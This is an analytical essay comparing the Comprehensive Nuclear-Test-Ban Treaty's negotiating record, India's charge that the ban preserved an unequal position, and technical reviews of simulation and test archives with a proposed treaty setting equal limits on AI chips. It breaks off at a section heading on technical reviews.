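# The nuclear test ban, the know-how it left untouched, and equal limits on AI chips

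## What the test ban stops, what it permits, and what an AI chip cap would limit

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT, or the test ban) forbids every state that joins it from carrying out a nuclear explosion. It opened for signature on 24 September 1996 and has never entered into force. The states that negotiated it had very different testing records. When it opened for signature, the United States had carried out 1,030 nuclear tests and India had carried out one.

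India said that the nuclear test ban, though equal on paper, would preserve an unequal position, because states with many past tests, weapons laboratories and supercomputers could go on improving their weapons without explosions. A newer idea, a treaty that would give rival states equal limits on the chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI), might also preserve an unequal position, because it too would restrict something physical and leave alone what each party has already learned.

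### What an explosive test shows a designer

All nuclear weapons rely on fission, the splitting of heavy atomic nuclei. Modern ones combine it with fusion, the joining of light nuclei, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Do Nuclear Weapons Work?* explains. When a nucleus of uranium-235 or plutonium-239 absorbs a neutron, it splits and releases two or three more, which can split further nuclei, according to *Nuclear Weapons Technology 101 for Policy Wonks* by the former weapon designer Goodwin (2021). The chain reaction sustains itself if each fission sets off at least one more on average, and this threshold matters for the law as well as the physics.

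A modern warhead's explosion begins in the primary, where chemical explosives squeeze nuclear material until a runaway fission chain reaction starts. The heat then starts fusion in a little hydrogen gas inside the primary, releasing a burst of neutrons that cause more fission and raise the yield. Designers call this boosting. The exploding primary then triggers the secondary, the fusion stage, as NTI's *Nuclear 101* describes. Because each step depends on the one before it, a primary that yields too little may fail to ignite the secondary. Designers therefore watch the performance margin, the gap between the lowest yield they expect from the primary and the lowest yield they need.

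Most of a weapon's parts lie outside this sequence. A typical modern US weapon has about 6,000 components, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002). The primary and secondary belong to its nuclear subsystem. Engineers can test fuzes, batteries and casings on the ground or in flight as often as they like, but the nuclear stages go through their full sequence only in a nuclear explosion.

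How much designers can learn from a nuclear test depends on its yield. JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, assessed what tests of different sizes would show in *Nuclear Testing* (Drell, Cornwall and colleagues, August 1995). It found that tests below four pounds of TNT require such drastic changes to the primary that designers learn little about how the real one performs. A limit of 100 tons would let them see some of the fission that comes before boosting, which is a partial and possibly misleading indicator. At around 500 tons the boost gas ignites, and designers can extrapolate to the full yield with some confidence. Certifying the repair of a very serious fault might take a test of more than 10 kilotons (a kiloton equals 1,000 tons of TNT), with the primary at full yield and the secondary ignited.

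Designers wanted tests mainly to develop new weapons. Most explosions were for "weapons development" or "weapons effects" (the study of what a blast does to its surroundings), according to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*. Testing also matters more for more advanced designs. The Arms Control Association's *The Future of Nuclear Weapons Without Nuclear Testing* ranks untested designs by how far their makers could trust them. The original solid-sphere implosion bomb ranks as the most trustworthy. Uncertainty rises with implosion systems that use less material, and again with a newcomer's boosted weapons. An untested two-stage thermonuclear weapon would inspire very little confidence. A test ban therefore hinders a state most when it tries to build a more advanced weapon than it has built before.

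### Who had tested, and how often

| State | Explosive tests | First test | Last test | Position on the CTBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,030 | 16 July 1945 | 23 September 1992 | Signed, not ratified |
| Soviet Union / Russia | 715 | 29 August 1949 | 24 October 1990 | Signed; ratified 2000, revoked 2023 |
| United Kingdom | 45 | 3 October 1952 | 26 November 1991 | Ratified 1998 |
| France | 210 | 13 February 1960 | 27 January 1996 | Ratified 1998 |
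| China | 45 | 16 October 1964 | 29 July 1996 | Signed, not ratified |
| India | 3 | 18 May 1974 | 13 May 1998 | Not signed |
| Pakistan | 2 | 28 May 1998 | 30 May 1998 | Not signed |
| North Korea | 6 | 9 October 2006 | 3 September 2017 | Not signed |
| Total | 2,056 | | | |

The counts come from the Arms Control Association, which treats simultaneous explosions as one test, so the five that Pakistan announced for 28 May 1998 appear as one. The American figure excludes the bombs dropped on Japan and the 24 joint tests with Britain that later US government lists include in their total of 1,054. The tally also omits a suspected explosion over the southern ocean in 1979 that many independent experts attribute to Israel but no government has officially confirmed.

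None of this changes the overall pattern much. The United States and the Soviet Union conducted 85 per cent of all tests, and the first five states in the table conducted all but 11. France and China were still testing in 1996, and China conducted its last test only eight weeks before the treaty opened for signature.

These states gained mainly data from their tests. A test archive is the measurements a state keeps from its past explosions and uses to check its computer simulations. Drell and colleagues based their high confidence in the American stockpile on 50 years of experience and more than 1,000 tests, including about 150 of modern weapon types in the previous two decades. They also recommended making full use of the archive to validate simulations of new accident scenarios. The treaty does not require any state to share or destroy these records.

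### What Article I forbids

Under the test ban's basic obligation, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026), each party promises not to set off any "nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" and to forbid and prevent them anywhere under its jurisdiction or control. It also promises not to cause, encourage or take part in an explosion by anyone else.

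The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 had already outlawed nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. States moved their testing underground, and the CTBT bans it there too. The words "any other nuclear explosion" cover blasts for supposedly peaceful purposes such as excavation. China tried for much of the negotiation to keep those lawful, but gave way in return for a clause that lets a later review conference consider them, though they could be permitted only by consensus. The US government's commentary on the treaty, which survives as the Federation of American Scientists' *Article I*, explains that the ban is this strict because any nuclear explosion can bring military benefits, whatever its stated purpose.

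Article I does not define a nuclear explosion. American negotiators decided at the outset that a technical definition was unnecessary and would probably cause trouble. The limit comes instead from the reading known as zero yield, under which a weapon experiment may not start a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, however small. President Clinton announced on 11 August 1995 that the United States would seek a "true zero yield" ban. Nuclear energy remains lawful, and the treaty permits power reactors, which run on chain reactions, because they do not explode.

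The zero-yield standard ruled out a ban that allowed small tests, a compromise the weapons laboratories might have liked. JASON had reported on that option eight days before Clinton's announcement. In the report, Drell and colleagues concluded that tests with yields of up to 500 tons could add to long-term confidence in the stockpile, but only if the United States kept conducting them, which would turn a comprehensive ban into a threshold treaty. They also found that tests too weak to start boosting had limited value for the United States. That finding concerned a state that had already conducted a thousand nuclear tests, and it does not necessarily apply to a state that has conducted only one.

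### What stays lawful

The American commentary lists many activities that Article I does not prohibit, starting with computer modelling. How far simulations can replace tests later became a technical dispute.

Subcritical experiments shock plutonium or uranium with explosives without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. They show how the metal behaves under pressures like those in a weapon. The United States conducted 28 in Nevada between 1997 and August 2014, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*. Russia reportedly began its own in 1998.

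The test ban also permits laser fusion, in which powerful lasers or particle beams heat fuel pellets a few millimetres wide until they release fusion energy in a rapid burst. One could call that burst a tiny nuclear explosion, but the United States had already stated in 1975, at a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, that an apparatus designed to contain such a release harmlessly inside a vessel is not a nuclear explosive device. The commentary applies the same reasoning to the National Ignition Facility, then a planned laser laboratory in California.

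The ban also does not cover chemical explosions, even large ones at a nuclear test site. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the American weapons programme, set one off underground in Nevada on 30 September 2026. NNSA (2026) said the explosion was meant to improve the United States' ability to detect low-yield nuclear explosions.

On the American reading, the treaty allows a state to design, develop and produce nuclear weapons, replace their parts and modify them, as long as it causes no nuclear explosion. Of the things the treaty permits, this matters most to the charge of inequality. The Arms Control Association, which favours the ban, agrees that nuclear-weapon states did not promise to give up their weapons, reduce their numbers or even stop developing them. So India's complaint on this point did not depend on a strained interpretation of the text.

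The treaty also allows preparations for a test. Some delegations wanted to ban them, but the others rejected the idea as unnecessary, hard to define and expensive to verify. According to the commentary hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, the United States also opposed a ban because it wanted to keep the basic ability to test again in case it ever left the treaty.

Much of this lawful work is part of what the United States calls stockpile stewardship, which keeps nuclear weapons reliable without explosive tests through inspection, experiments and computer simulation. Warheads need this work even if nobody wants to improve them. Tritium, one of the gases that boost the primary, has a half-life of about 12 years, explosives and other materials age, and a factory may no longer be able to make a part by the original process. Drell and colleagues argued that the programme must also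 keep an experienced body of scientists and engineers, and they worried about motivating people in a field that had lost some of its glamour with the end of explosive testing.

### The treaty's legal status in late 2026

By July 2026, 188 states had signed the treaty and 179 had ratified it, according to CTBTO (2026), the Vienna organisation that prepares for its entry into force. Tonga joined most recently, signing and ratifying the treaty on 7 July (Dutch Treaty Database, *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*).

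The treaty takes effect 180 days after all 44 states named in its Annex 2 have ratified it. These states took part in the 1996 session of the Conference on Disarmament, where the final negotiations took place, and had nuclear power or research reactors on the lists of the International Atomic Energy Agency (CTBTO, 2025). Nine ratifications are missing: those of China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed the treaty either.

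Russia is on the list because President Putin revoked its 2000 ratification in November 2023. Moscow pointed to the United States, whose Senate had rejected the treaty 51 to 48 in 1999 and had not approved it since, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Russia remains a signatory.

The ban has still had effects. The CTBTO counts tests on only 10 occasions since 1996, compared with more than 2,000 tests in the previous five decades. No state that had signed the treaty conducted any of the 10. More than 90 per cent of the 337 planned monitoring facilities already work, and the network detected all six of North Korea's declared tests. On-site inspections cannot begin until the treaty enters into force.

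This restraint now looks less secure than it does from the figures alone. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reports that both the United States and Russia threatened in late 2025 to resume testing. President Trump also accused Russia and China of already testing, which both deny. Even with the treaty in force, a party could withdraw on six months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" had put its supreme interests at risk (Peace and Health Blog, 2026).

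### What an AI chip cap would limit

Compute is the computing capacity used to train and run AI systems. It comes mostly from specialised chips in large data centres, and engineers measure it in arithmetic operations. An AI chip cap is an agreed limit on how much of this hardware each party may have. If a treaty counts chips, a party can add capacity within the limit by replacing old chips with faster ones, so a careful drafter would count total computing capacity instead.

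"Cap" can mean at least three things, which affect a leader and a follower quite differently. In an invented example, one state has 10 million chips and its rival has 2 million of the same type.

A freeze holds each party at what it has now, so the leader keeps 10 million, the follower keeps 2 million, and the treaty fixes the ratio at five to one.

An equal chip cap sets the same limit for the leader and the follower. If the leader has 10 million chips and the follower has 2 million, a cap of 5 million requires the leader to give up half its chips and allows the follower to buy 3 million more. Under a cap of 10 million, the leader gives up nothing and the follower may catch up, if it can afford the chips and find a seller. This form of cap most resembles the test ban, which sets an equal limit of zero on new explosions.

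A limit on growth controls how many chips each party adds. An equal limit can be set as a percentage or as a number of chips, and the results differ greatly. If both parties may grow by 20 per cent a year, the ratio stays at five to one, but the gap widens from 8 million chips to about 20 million after five years. If both may add a million chips a year, the gap stays at 8 million, but after five years the totals are 15 million and 7 million, and the ratio has fallen to about two to one.

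Hardware is only part of what makes an AI system capable. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute, and it improves when researchers find better training methods, prepare better data or write better software. Multiplying the two gives effective compute:

effective compute = compute × algorithmic efficiency

If two states each have 5 million chips under an equal ceiling, but one has methods three times as efficient, that state has three times the effective compute, even though inspectors would correctly count the same number of chips on each side. The advantage comes from retained know-how, which is the data, methods, software and skill that a party keeps when an agreement limits a physical activity or input. Such a lead can shrink through diffusion, the spread of the leader's methods to followers by publication, hiring, copying or theft,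 but it can also grow if the leader finds new methods faster than the old ones spread.

Parties to a cap would also worry about cheating and sudden exit. Breakout time is how long a party that leaves or cheats on an agreement needs to gain a decisive advantage. The response window is the time the others have to detect the breakout and respond before it succeeds. If a state needs eight months from its first secret data centre to a decisive lead, and its rivals notice after six, they have two months left to act. Better algorithms can shorten breakout time because they get more effective compute from the same number of hidden chips.

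## The negotiating record: the charge of inequality and the answers to it

India supported the test ban when negotiations opened in January 1994, but announced in June 1996 that it would not sign. The charge of inequality developed during these talks, which took place in the Conference on Disarmament, a body in Geneva that decides by consensus. Governments' statements there are good evidence of what they feared and wanted, but much weaker evidence of whether laboratory work can replace a nuclear explosion, because no government in the talks was neutral on that question.

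### Opening demands

In 1993 India joined the United States and more than 100 other states in sponsoring the UN resolution that called for a test ban. In *India and the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, Mistry (1998) reviewed India's 1994 statements and found no call to ban subcritical experiments or close test sites. India's ambassador, Satish Chandra, asked for a ban with no permitted yield and no exceptions. He described the test ban as an early stage of nuclear disarmament but did not make India's signature depend on the later stages. India also wanted the treaty to take effect only once certain "key" countries had ratified it, and Mistry infers that India expected to be one of them.

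The five recognised nuclear powers wanted to keep some explosions legal. *Unfinished Business* (Johnson, 2009) is a history of the talks by a campaigner who reported on them from Geneva. It gives the yields, measured as a weight of TNT, that each power sought to keep legal in private meetings of the five.

| State | Yield it wanted to permit | Other exception it sought | Accepted zero yield |
|---|---|---|---|
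| United States | 1.8 kg | Easy exit after ten years | 11 August 1995 |
| United Kingdom | About 45 kg | Occasional safety tests | 14 September 1995 |
| Russia | 10 tons | None firmly | 14 May 1996 |
| France | 100–300 tons | Occasional safety tests | 10 August 1995 |
| China | Officially none; perhaps 500 tons if the others insisted on a threshold | Peaceful explosions | 28 March 1996 |

These figures come from reports of closed meetings, because the five never discussed them openly in the conference. If they are roughly right, unequal experience seems to have mattered among the nuclear powers too. Apart from Britain, which had relied on the American test site since 1962, the more tests a state had already conducted, the smaller the explosions it still asked for.

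Other delegations were suspicious of the low American figure because they believed that American technology could extract considerable design information even from a 1.8 kg experiment, according to the Acronym Institute's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1996), a report by the disarmament group that Johnson directed. JASON, however, found that designers learn little from tests that small. A simpler explanation is that the United States needed new explosions least because it already had data from a thousand tests.

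China complained in its first major statement that loopholes would help the more advanced powers go on improving their weapons. Miguel Marín Bosch, the Mexican ambassador who chaired the talks in 1994, made the point more generally a year later. Johnson reports him as saying that technologically advanced nations move to ban a weapon or an activity for everyone else once they can do without it themselves. France said openly that it wanted "a treaty to prohibit nuclear tests, not a treaty to prohibit nuclear arms", and it expected to acquire the means to simulate explosions.

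Britain and France defended their proposal to allow safety tests by arguing that their arsenals were smaller and less varied than those of Russia and the United States, so they could not simply retire a doubtful weapon. India and Pakistan replied, in effect, that a state should eliminate any weapon whose safety it doubted. The larger nuclear powers also disliked the proposal, because no inspector could tell a safety test from a test of a better design. Britain withdrew it on 6 April 1995, and France did not object.

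### India widens its demand

In April 1995, India was still repeating its positions of 1993 and 1994. On 11 May, the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) made it permanent. The NPT recognises five nuclear-weapon states and forbids all its other members to acquire such weapons, and India had always refused to join because it considered this discriminatory. China exploded a bomb on 15 May. On 13 June, President Chirac announced that France would resume testing, and on 18 June the American defence secretary, William Perry, acknowledged that the United States was considering permitting tests with yields of up to several hundred tons.

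At a meeting on 27 June about the treaty's scope, India proposed banning explosions and also "any release of nuclear energy" that results from assembling or compressing fissile or fusion material, whether with chemical explosive or by other means. Mistry reads this as the first sign that India wanted to stop subcritical experiments. The proposal would certainly have banned hydronuclear experiments, in which a chain reaction starts but yields very little energy, but not computer simulation, which releases no nuclear energy. It therefore did not address the advantage in computers, which, along with the advantage in laboratories, was later central to India's complaint.

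Indonesia had argued since 1994 that the ban should include simulation on supercomputers, and it now proposed that the conference prohibit all nuclear weapon testing, explosive or not.

Australian, British and German diplomats publicly derided the Indian text, and Johnson lists real faults in it. It appeared to allow peaceful nuclear explosions, which India said it opposed, and to forbid laser fusion, which India hoped to develop. It also bound states to prevent releases of nuclear energy in places beyond their control. India offered to redraft the text, but Western delegations did not answer. In 1996 it inserted the word "rapid" before "assembly" in the hope of sparing civilian research. The laser fusion problem seems the most instructive of these faults, because India wanted to separate weapons research from ordinary science and could not find wording that protected its own science.

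### Zero yield and the safeguards

In the summer of 1995 the Pentagon pressed for a threshold of 500 tons, which the Department of Energy and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency opposed. Several things pushed President Clinton towards a threshold of zero. The five powers could not agree on any other number, the JASON study had found little value in small tests, and 137 members of Congress signed letters for a total ban. Campaigners also collected more than 35,000 letters and messages. Abroad, consumers boycotted French wine and protesters gathered outside French embassies. France announced its support for a complete ban on 10 August, and Clinton did the same a day later.

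In March, Australia had already tabled the wording they endorsed, and the United States, Britain and France had all backed it while they still wanted to permit small explosions. The zero-yield decision therefore changed only how these governments read the text. Britain had no test site of its own and little choice but to follow. Russia was furious, by Johnson's account. It took nine months to confirm its agreement and claimed that the United States had promised it computers.

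Clinton attached six conditions, which he called safeguards. He promised a well-funded, long-term stockpile stewardship programme and modern nuclear laboratories. The United States would keep a basic capability to resume testing, continue to improve its monitoring of other states' tests, and maintain its intelligence on nuclear programmes worldwide. If his advisers could no longer certify a weapon type critical to the American deterrent, he would be prepared to withdraw from the treaty and test. Johnson says Clinton offered the safeguards to win support from the laboratories, Congress and the Pentagon, and notes that President Kennedy had made similar promises to get the partial test ban of 1963. Britain then attached similar conditions, and in May 1996 Russia produced a list that closely resembled Clinton's.

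This is probably the strongest support for India's charge in the record, because it comes from the American government, which gave up explosions and, in the same speech, committed itself to paying for the knowledge that would replace them. But the safeguards concern keeping existing weapons safe and reliable, which is not evidence of a plan to improve them. Johnson also thinks the compromise was necessary to save the negotiations. If so, the ban may not have been possible without well-funded laboratories.

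Late in 1995 the Department of Energy made the reassurance harder to believe by announcing subcritical experiments on warhead components, which would begin in Nevada the following June and use small quantities of weapon-grade plutonium. It handled the announcement so clumsily that some people in Washington suspected treaty opponents in the laboratories of sabotage. Egypt, Pakistan and Sri Lanka criticised the plan when the talks resumed in January.

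### The last tests before the ban

France conducted six explosions between 5 September 1995 and 27 January 1996, two fewer than the maximum Chirac had announced. Johnson says the explosions were meant to prepare the laboratories to maintain the arsenal without testing. That fits what France had said in 1994, when its simulation was not yet good enough to rely on. It had tried to write safety tests or a generous threshold into the treaty, either of which could have let it collect the missing data later. When both attempts failed, it tested before the deadline. Switzerland pointed out to the conference that experts disagreed on whether a state must test to keep its weapons safe. After its tests, France pledged to dismantle its test facilities in the Pacific, giving up something that Clinton's safeguards preserved.

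There is less evidence on China. It tested twice in 1995 and twice in 1996, and the explosion of May 1995 had a yield of 85 to 110 kilotons. Its diplomats complained of being rushed and repeated that their target of concluding the treaty "no later than 1996" also meant no earlier. Johnson infers that the Chinese military and nuclear establishments were not yet ready to stop. China appears to have been finishing a programme before a deadline, but this evidence does not show what the tests were for, and it would be a guess to say they were meant to gather data for simulation.

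India may have considered testing in the same interval. The *New York Times* reported in December 1995 that it appeared to be preparing a test at Pokharan, in the Rajasthan desert. India denied that it intended to test, and Prime Minister Narasimha Rao seems to have called off the preparations. Mistry lists the threat of sanctions as one of the reasons. France's tests had hurt its wine sales and angered its neighbours, and it returned to the talks in January 1996 with the test data.

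### India's case in 1996

In January 1996 Arundhati Ghose, who had succeeded Chandra as India's ambassador, said that the partial ban of 1963 had driven testing underground and that "we do not wish the CTBT to drive testing into the laboratories" of the states that could afford it. She tabled three papers proposing explicit language against improving nuclear weapons and tying both the preamble and the treaty's entry into force to a timetable for eliminating them. Johnson gives the timetable as ten years. In March India added that the limits of verification should not determine what the treaty banned.

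Ghose made the fullest version of the inequality charge on 20 August, when the draft was already final. She named the techniques that worried her: subcritical testing, weapon-related uses of laser ignition, and advanced computer simulation that draws on extensive data from past explosions. Together, she said, these would lead to a fourth generation of nuclear weapons even under a ban on explosions. This was also the most exact version of the charge, since only a state with a large test archive could use that route. It was a forecast about physics and engineering, and its accuracy does not depend on India's wish for it to be taken seriously.

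Other states had made similar complaints, some of them before India. Indonesia withdrew its proposal to ban non-explosive testing in February 1996 and accepted the Australian text. Iran revived the idea in a model treaty the same month, but no delegation took it up. According to the United Nations' *United States Calls on Disarmament Conference to Accept Draft Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty* (1996), Pakistan complained on 1 August that the draft was not comprehensive because it banned only nuclear explosions, not all nuclear tests.

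After the General Assembly adopted the treaty by 158 votes to 3, India's UN representative, Prakash Shah, claimed that almost every non-aligned speaker had shared India's objection to non-explosive testing (United Nations, *Press Conference Sponsored by India*, 1996). Shah was on the losing side, so he may have overstated the agreement. The Acronym Institute's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997) supports a milder version of his claim. It lists non-explosive testing and the further development of weapons first among four main criticisms in the debate, most of which came from states that supported the treaty anyway.

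### Holum's answer

John Holum, the director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, answered the charge before Ghose put it in its final form. In Geneva on 23 January 1996, he listed technologies that the United States could not confidently pursue without testing, including an X-ray laser powered by a nuclear explosion, microwave weapons, enhanced-radiation weapons and very small warheads known as mini-nukes and micro-nukes. He said that keeping existing designs safe was "a far cry from the confident development of new ones", according to the text kept by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 1996).

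In January Holum claimed only that designers could not be "confident" in new designs without tests, not that they could produce none. By 1 August, in another speech kept by FAS (1996), he was claiming outright that American stewardship would not provide the means to build new types of nuclear weapons. He was promoting the treaty in both speeches, and the first came soon after the announcement about subcritical experiments had damaged American credibility.

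Even if Holum was right about new designs, he answered only half of India's complaint. Ghose had predicted that the nuclear powers would keep advancing, and Holum replied that they would not get far. But India also objected that the ban would leave them with everything they already had. Holum conceded that it would, since the purpose of stewardship was to keep tested designs in service.

The Arms Control Association agrees with Holum that the ban put radically new weapons, such as the X-ray laser, out of reach. But it says a state might still design and even build new weapons "within its existing range of experience", though without full confidence in them. In practice, then, the weapons a state could develop under the ban depended on what it had already tested, and India had tested only a single explosion.

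### The problem of inspecting laboratories

Supporters of the draft also argued that nobody could police a wider ban. To check that no state was carrying out subcritical experiments, inspectors would have to watch possible test sites and research laboratories continuously. Mistry judges that this would have cost too much, that most governments would have refused it, and that a country might still have experimented undetected. India itself had asked in 1993 for a treaty that was "effective and verifiable". Its negotiators later decided that the balance between verification and scope had been lost, and they concentrated on scope because there were few of them.

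Delegations used the difficulty of verification to argue both for and against allowing very small nuclear explosions. In 1994 some said the treaty should tolerate them because monitors might miss them anyway. From early 1995 opponents argued that small tests should be banned because lawful experiments at a test site would look much like preparations for unlawful ones. This argument helped bring about the zero-yield ban.

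The objection was real, but it shows only that India's remedy was impractical. The nuclear powers also rejected a remedy that would have been easier to check, Iran's proposal to close the known test sites and destroy their equipment. Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and others supported it, and India showed interest for a time. The United States refused because the sites were also research laboratories. Iran's supporters never produced a treaty text, which made the proposal easier to refuse.

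### The compromise in the preamble

Since the binding articles would ban only explosions, the dispute over improving weapons moved to the preamble, which sets out a treaty's purposes without imposing duties. India wanted the preamble to describe an end to the "qualitative improvement and development" of nuclear weapons as the treaty's principal objective. Britain would agree only to describe it as a consequence of the treaty. Pakistan asked for a separate article on objectives to make Holum's assurances part of the treaty's terms.

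The chairman, Jaap Ramaker of the Netherlands, proposed a compromise in his draft of 28 May 1996. It described the end of nuclear explosions as "constraining" states' efforts to develop and improve nuclear weapons, and as putting a stop to work on advanced new types. A month later, 13 non-aligned states asked for stronger wording, under which the treaty "should end" development and improvement altogether. Britain, France and the United States rejected it, and the final treaty kept "constraining".

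Three nuclear powers declined a sentence committing the treaty to end the improvement of nuclear weapons, and accepted one saying that test bans slow it down. They may only have feared that critics would cite the stronger wording against routine repairs. Still, the preamble they accepted implies that some improvement could continue, which was India's point. India did win one small addition, a requirement that review conferences consider whether the aims of the preamble are being realised. The Acronym Institute counts this as the only language from Ghose's January papers to reach the final text.

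### What else moved India

India's motives do not settle whether its argument was correct, but they affect how much we can infer from its refusal. India's demands grew between April and June 1995, though there was no new discovery about simulation in that time. The extension of the NPT best explains the timing. Mistry reports that Indian officials and analysts had wrongly expected the NPT conference to agree to a limited extension, and that they transferred their long opposition from the NPT to the test ban. The French and Chinese announcements of those weeks gave them further reasons for opposing it. India also had a practical interest in raising disarmament in Geneva, because it had no seat in the NPT's review process. In the official record of the Conference on Disarmament, Ghose insists that the commitment to eliminate nuclear weapons was not solely part of an NPT bargain.

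The 1996 election helps to explain the change of tone. In March India's foreign secretary had told the conference that nuclear weapons were not essential to the country's security. India voted in April and May, a government of the Hindu nationalist BJP lasted less than two weeks, and a weak minority coalition took office on 1 June. On 20 June Ghose said that India "cannot accept any restraints on its capability" while other countries refused to give up their weapons, and she announced that it would not sign. Mistry argues that a minority government could not risk defending a treaty that the press and all the main parties had attacked. The election cannot explain why India had proposed a wider scope a year earlier, though it may explain why no one in Delhi looked for a way to reverse the decision not to sign.

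The entry-into-force clause mattered less to India's refusal to sign than its later statements suggest. Gujral (1996), the foreign minister, told parliament in his *Statement re Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* that the text had other unacceptable features, "particularly" this clause. But the list of 44 required states, which included India, appeared on 28 June, eight days after Ghose announced India's decision not to sign. The May draft had already made entry into force depend on India by another formula, and she had objected to that too. However, India had also said that it would let others adopt the treaty unless the clause bound it. The clause therefore explains India's veto in August much better than it explains the decision not to sign.

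Johnson considers India's wish to keep its own nuclear option the main reason for its refusal to sign. She points out that India's non-aligned partners expected it to ask for disarmament language in the preamble, where they could have supported it. India instead made a disarmament timetable a condition of entry into force, which the nuclear powers were certain to reject, and many negotiators concluded that it was preparing an excuse. Patil and Kumar attribute India's refusal both to a worsening security outlook and to a real desire to avoid a discriminatory regime.

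There is some evidence against Johnson's reading. Indian diplomats insisted that the dates were negotiable, and in August Ghose said that India had wanted a commitment to disarmament rather than a rigid schedule. According to the Acronym Institute, the Western nuclear powers decided that the demand was a tactic and barely engaged with it. So nobody found out whether India would have settled for less.

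Comparing India with other states reveals more than any of the speeches. Indonesia, Iran and Egypt shared much of the complaint about unequal treatment but still signed, so the complaint, sincere or not, was not enough by itself to keep a state out. Unlike these three, India had a weapons option that the ban would freeze at a very early stage. This gave it a selfish reason to refuse and also made the inequality more damaging to it. Pakistan had such an option too, and it endorsed the draft but would not sign while India stayed out.

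India's position softened after it tested again in May 1998. It declared a moratorium and said it would consider accepting some of the treaty's undertakings, and in September Prime Minister Vajpayee told the United Nations that India wanted to conclude talks on joining. The treaty still permitted subcritical experiments and simulation, as it had in 1996. *CTBT at 20* (2016), a commentary from the Indian defence institute IDSA, shows that India still calls for equal obligations, but also suggests that India might not need to test again.

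## Technical reviews: what old test data and supercomputers can replace

Ghose's warning about simulation and Holum's reassurance were both claims about what designers can do without new explosions. Expert panels with access to the American weapons laboratories studied this between 1995 and 2012, and their findings partly support both claims. The extent of that support depends on how far anyone can trust a simulation of an untested design.

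### How designers build and check a simulation

A weapon simulation is a computer program, which designers call a code, that calculates how a warhead's materials move, heat up and react from one instant to the next. Designers start with physical models made up of equations. Some equations describe how metal and gas flow under enormous pressure, and others describe how neutrons move through the material and how many fissions they cause.

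The equations require laboratory measurements of, for example, how plutonium's pressure changes with its density and temperature (its equation of state) and how likely a neutron is to cause fission when it hits a nucleus. By 2002, as the National Academy of Sciences noted, libraries of neutron data, much equation-of-state data, and simple one- and two-dimensional codes were widely available.

Engineers then check the code against larger experiments. At Los Alamos they set off the explosives around a mock-up in which another material replaces the plutonium, take X-ray pictures of the implosion from two directions, and compare the position of each part with the code's prediction. According to the National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), the pictures cover the implosion almost to the moment a real weapon would explode.

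Laboratories can reproduce only parts of what happens after that moment. Laser fusion creates some of the right conditions in a tiny target, but no laboratory can take a whole weapon through boosting and the ignition of its secondary. Designers depend on the test archive for those stages. They run the code on a device their country exploded decades ago and compare the results with the measurements. A mismatch means something in the models is wrong.

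A fast computer is much less useful without an archive of past test results. Suppose two versions of a code match every laboratory measurement but treat boosting differently, so that one predicts a yield of 100 units for a certain primary and the other predicts 60. A state that once exploded a similar primary can look up the result and discard the worse version. Without such a record, even a computer a thousand times faster would only produce the same two predictions sooner, without showing which is more accurate.

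American designers created much of the current arsenal on mainframes of the 1970s and early 1980s that performed ten million operations a second. By 2000 a personal computer could perform a billion. The National Academy of Sciences still expected that states seeking nuclear weapons could build only relatively simple ones without testing, even with computers this fast. It thought boosted and thermonuclear weapons would stay with the few states that already had them, unless one of those states shared a design.

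Old test data has large gaps that only calculation can fill. American designers never tested a weapon across the full range of conditions that the military specified, and only a small fraction of the designs they exploded were identical to the ones that entered service. *Stockpile Stewardship Considerations*, a chapter of the National Academies' 2002 report, explains that they used computer codes to estimate the rest. Faster computers have improved these estimates. The computing capability available to American designers grew about 100,000-fold between the mid-1990s and 2012, which matters because ageing tends to cause off-centre faults, such as cracks and corrosion, that a two-dimensional calculation cannot represent.

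A state's number of tests is only a rough guide to the value of its archive. The National Academies considered the data from the last 25 years or so the most relevant, because many of those tests had good instruments and bore directly on weapons still in service.

### Margins and uncertainties

American laboratories express their confidence in a weapon through a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties. For each property that matters, such as the yield of the primary, they estimate a margin, M, and an uncertainty, U. The margin is the difference between the best estimate of the property and the threshold it has to reach. The uncertainty is how far off the best estimate and the threshold may be. Designers have high confidence that the weapon will work if M/U is well above one, and less if it is close to one or lower.

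The performance margin JASON used in 1995 started from the lowest yield designers expected, so it already included some of the uncertainty that the newer method puts into U.

The numbers below are invented and in arbitrary units. For simplicity, U is the sum of the two uncertainties.

| Design | Best estimate of primary yield | Yield the secondary needs | M | U | M/U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested design | 130 ± 6 | 100 ± 4 | 30 | 10 | 3.0 |
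| Tested design with one part made by a new process | 130 ± 11 | 100 ± 4 | 30 | 15 | 2.0 |
| New design outside the tested range | 140 ± 35 | 100 ± 15 | 40 | 50 | 0.8 |

The new design has the largest margin and the lowest ratio. Its calculated yield looks better, but the archive contains nothing similar to compare it with. On these numbers, the primary might produce only 105 units when the secondary needs 115, in which case the weapon would fail.

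Designers can raise M/U by reducing U through experiments and better models, or by increasing M with fresher boost gas. Past tests have shown that fresher gas works in the relevant weapons. If the gas raised the tested design's best estimate to 140, M/U would rise from 3 to 4. The 1995 JASON panel and the 2002 committee both recommended such changes as insurance against ageing and small manufacturing differences.

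The method is only as reliable as its estimate of U, which is also weakest for designs far from those tested. The 2002 committee admitted that even for weapons in service, designers in many cases knew the minimum primary yield only from "calculations of uncertain validity". Ten years later the National Research Council noted that some American warheads had relatively low ratios of margin to uncertainty, but it did not say which.

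### The reviews and their limits

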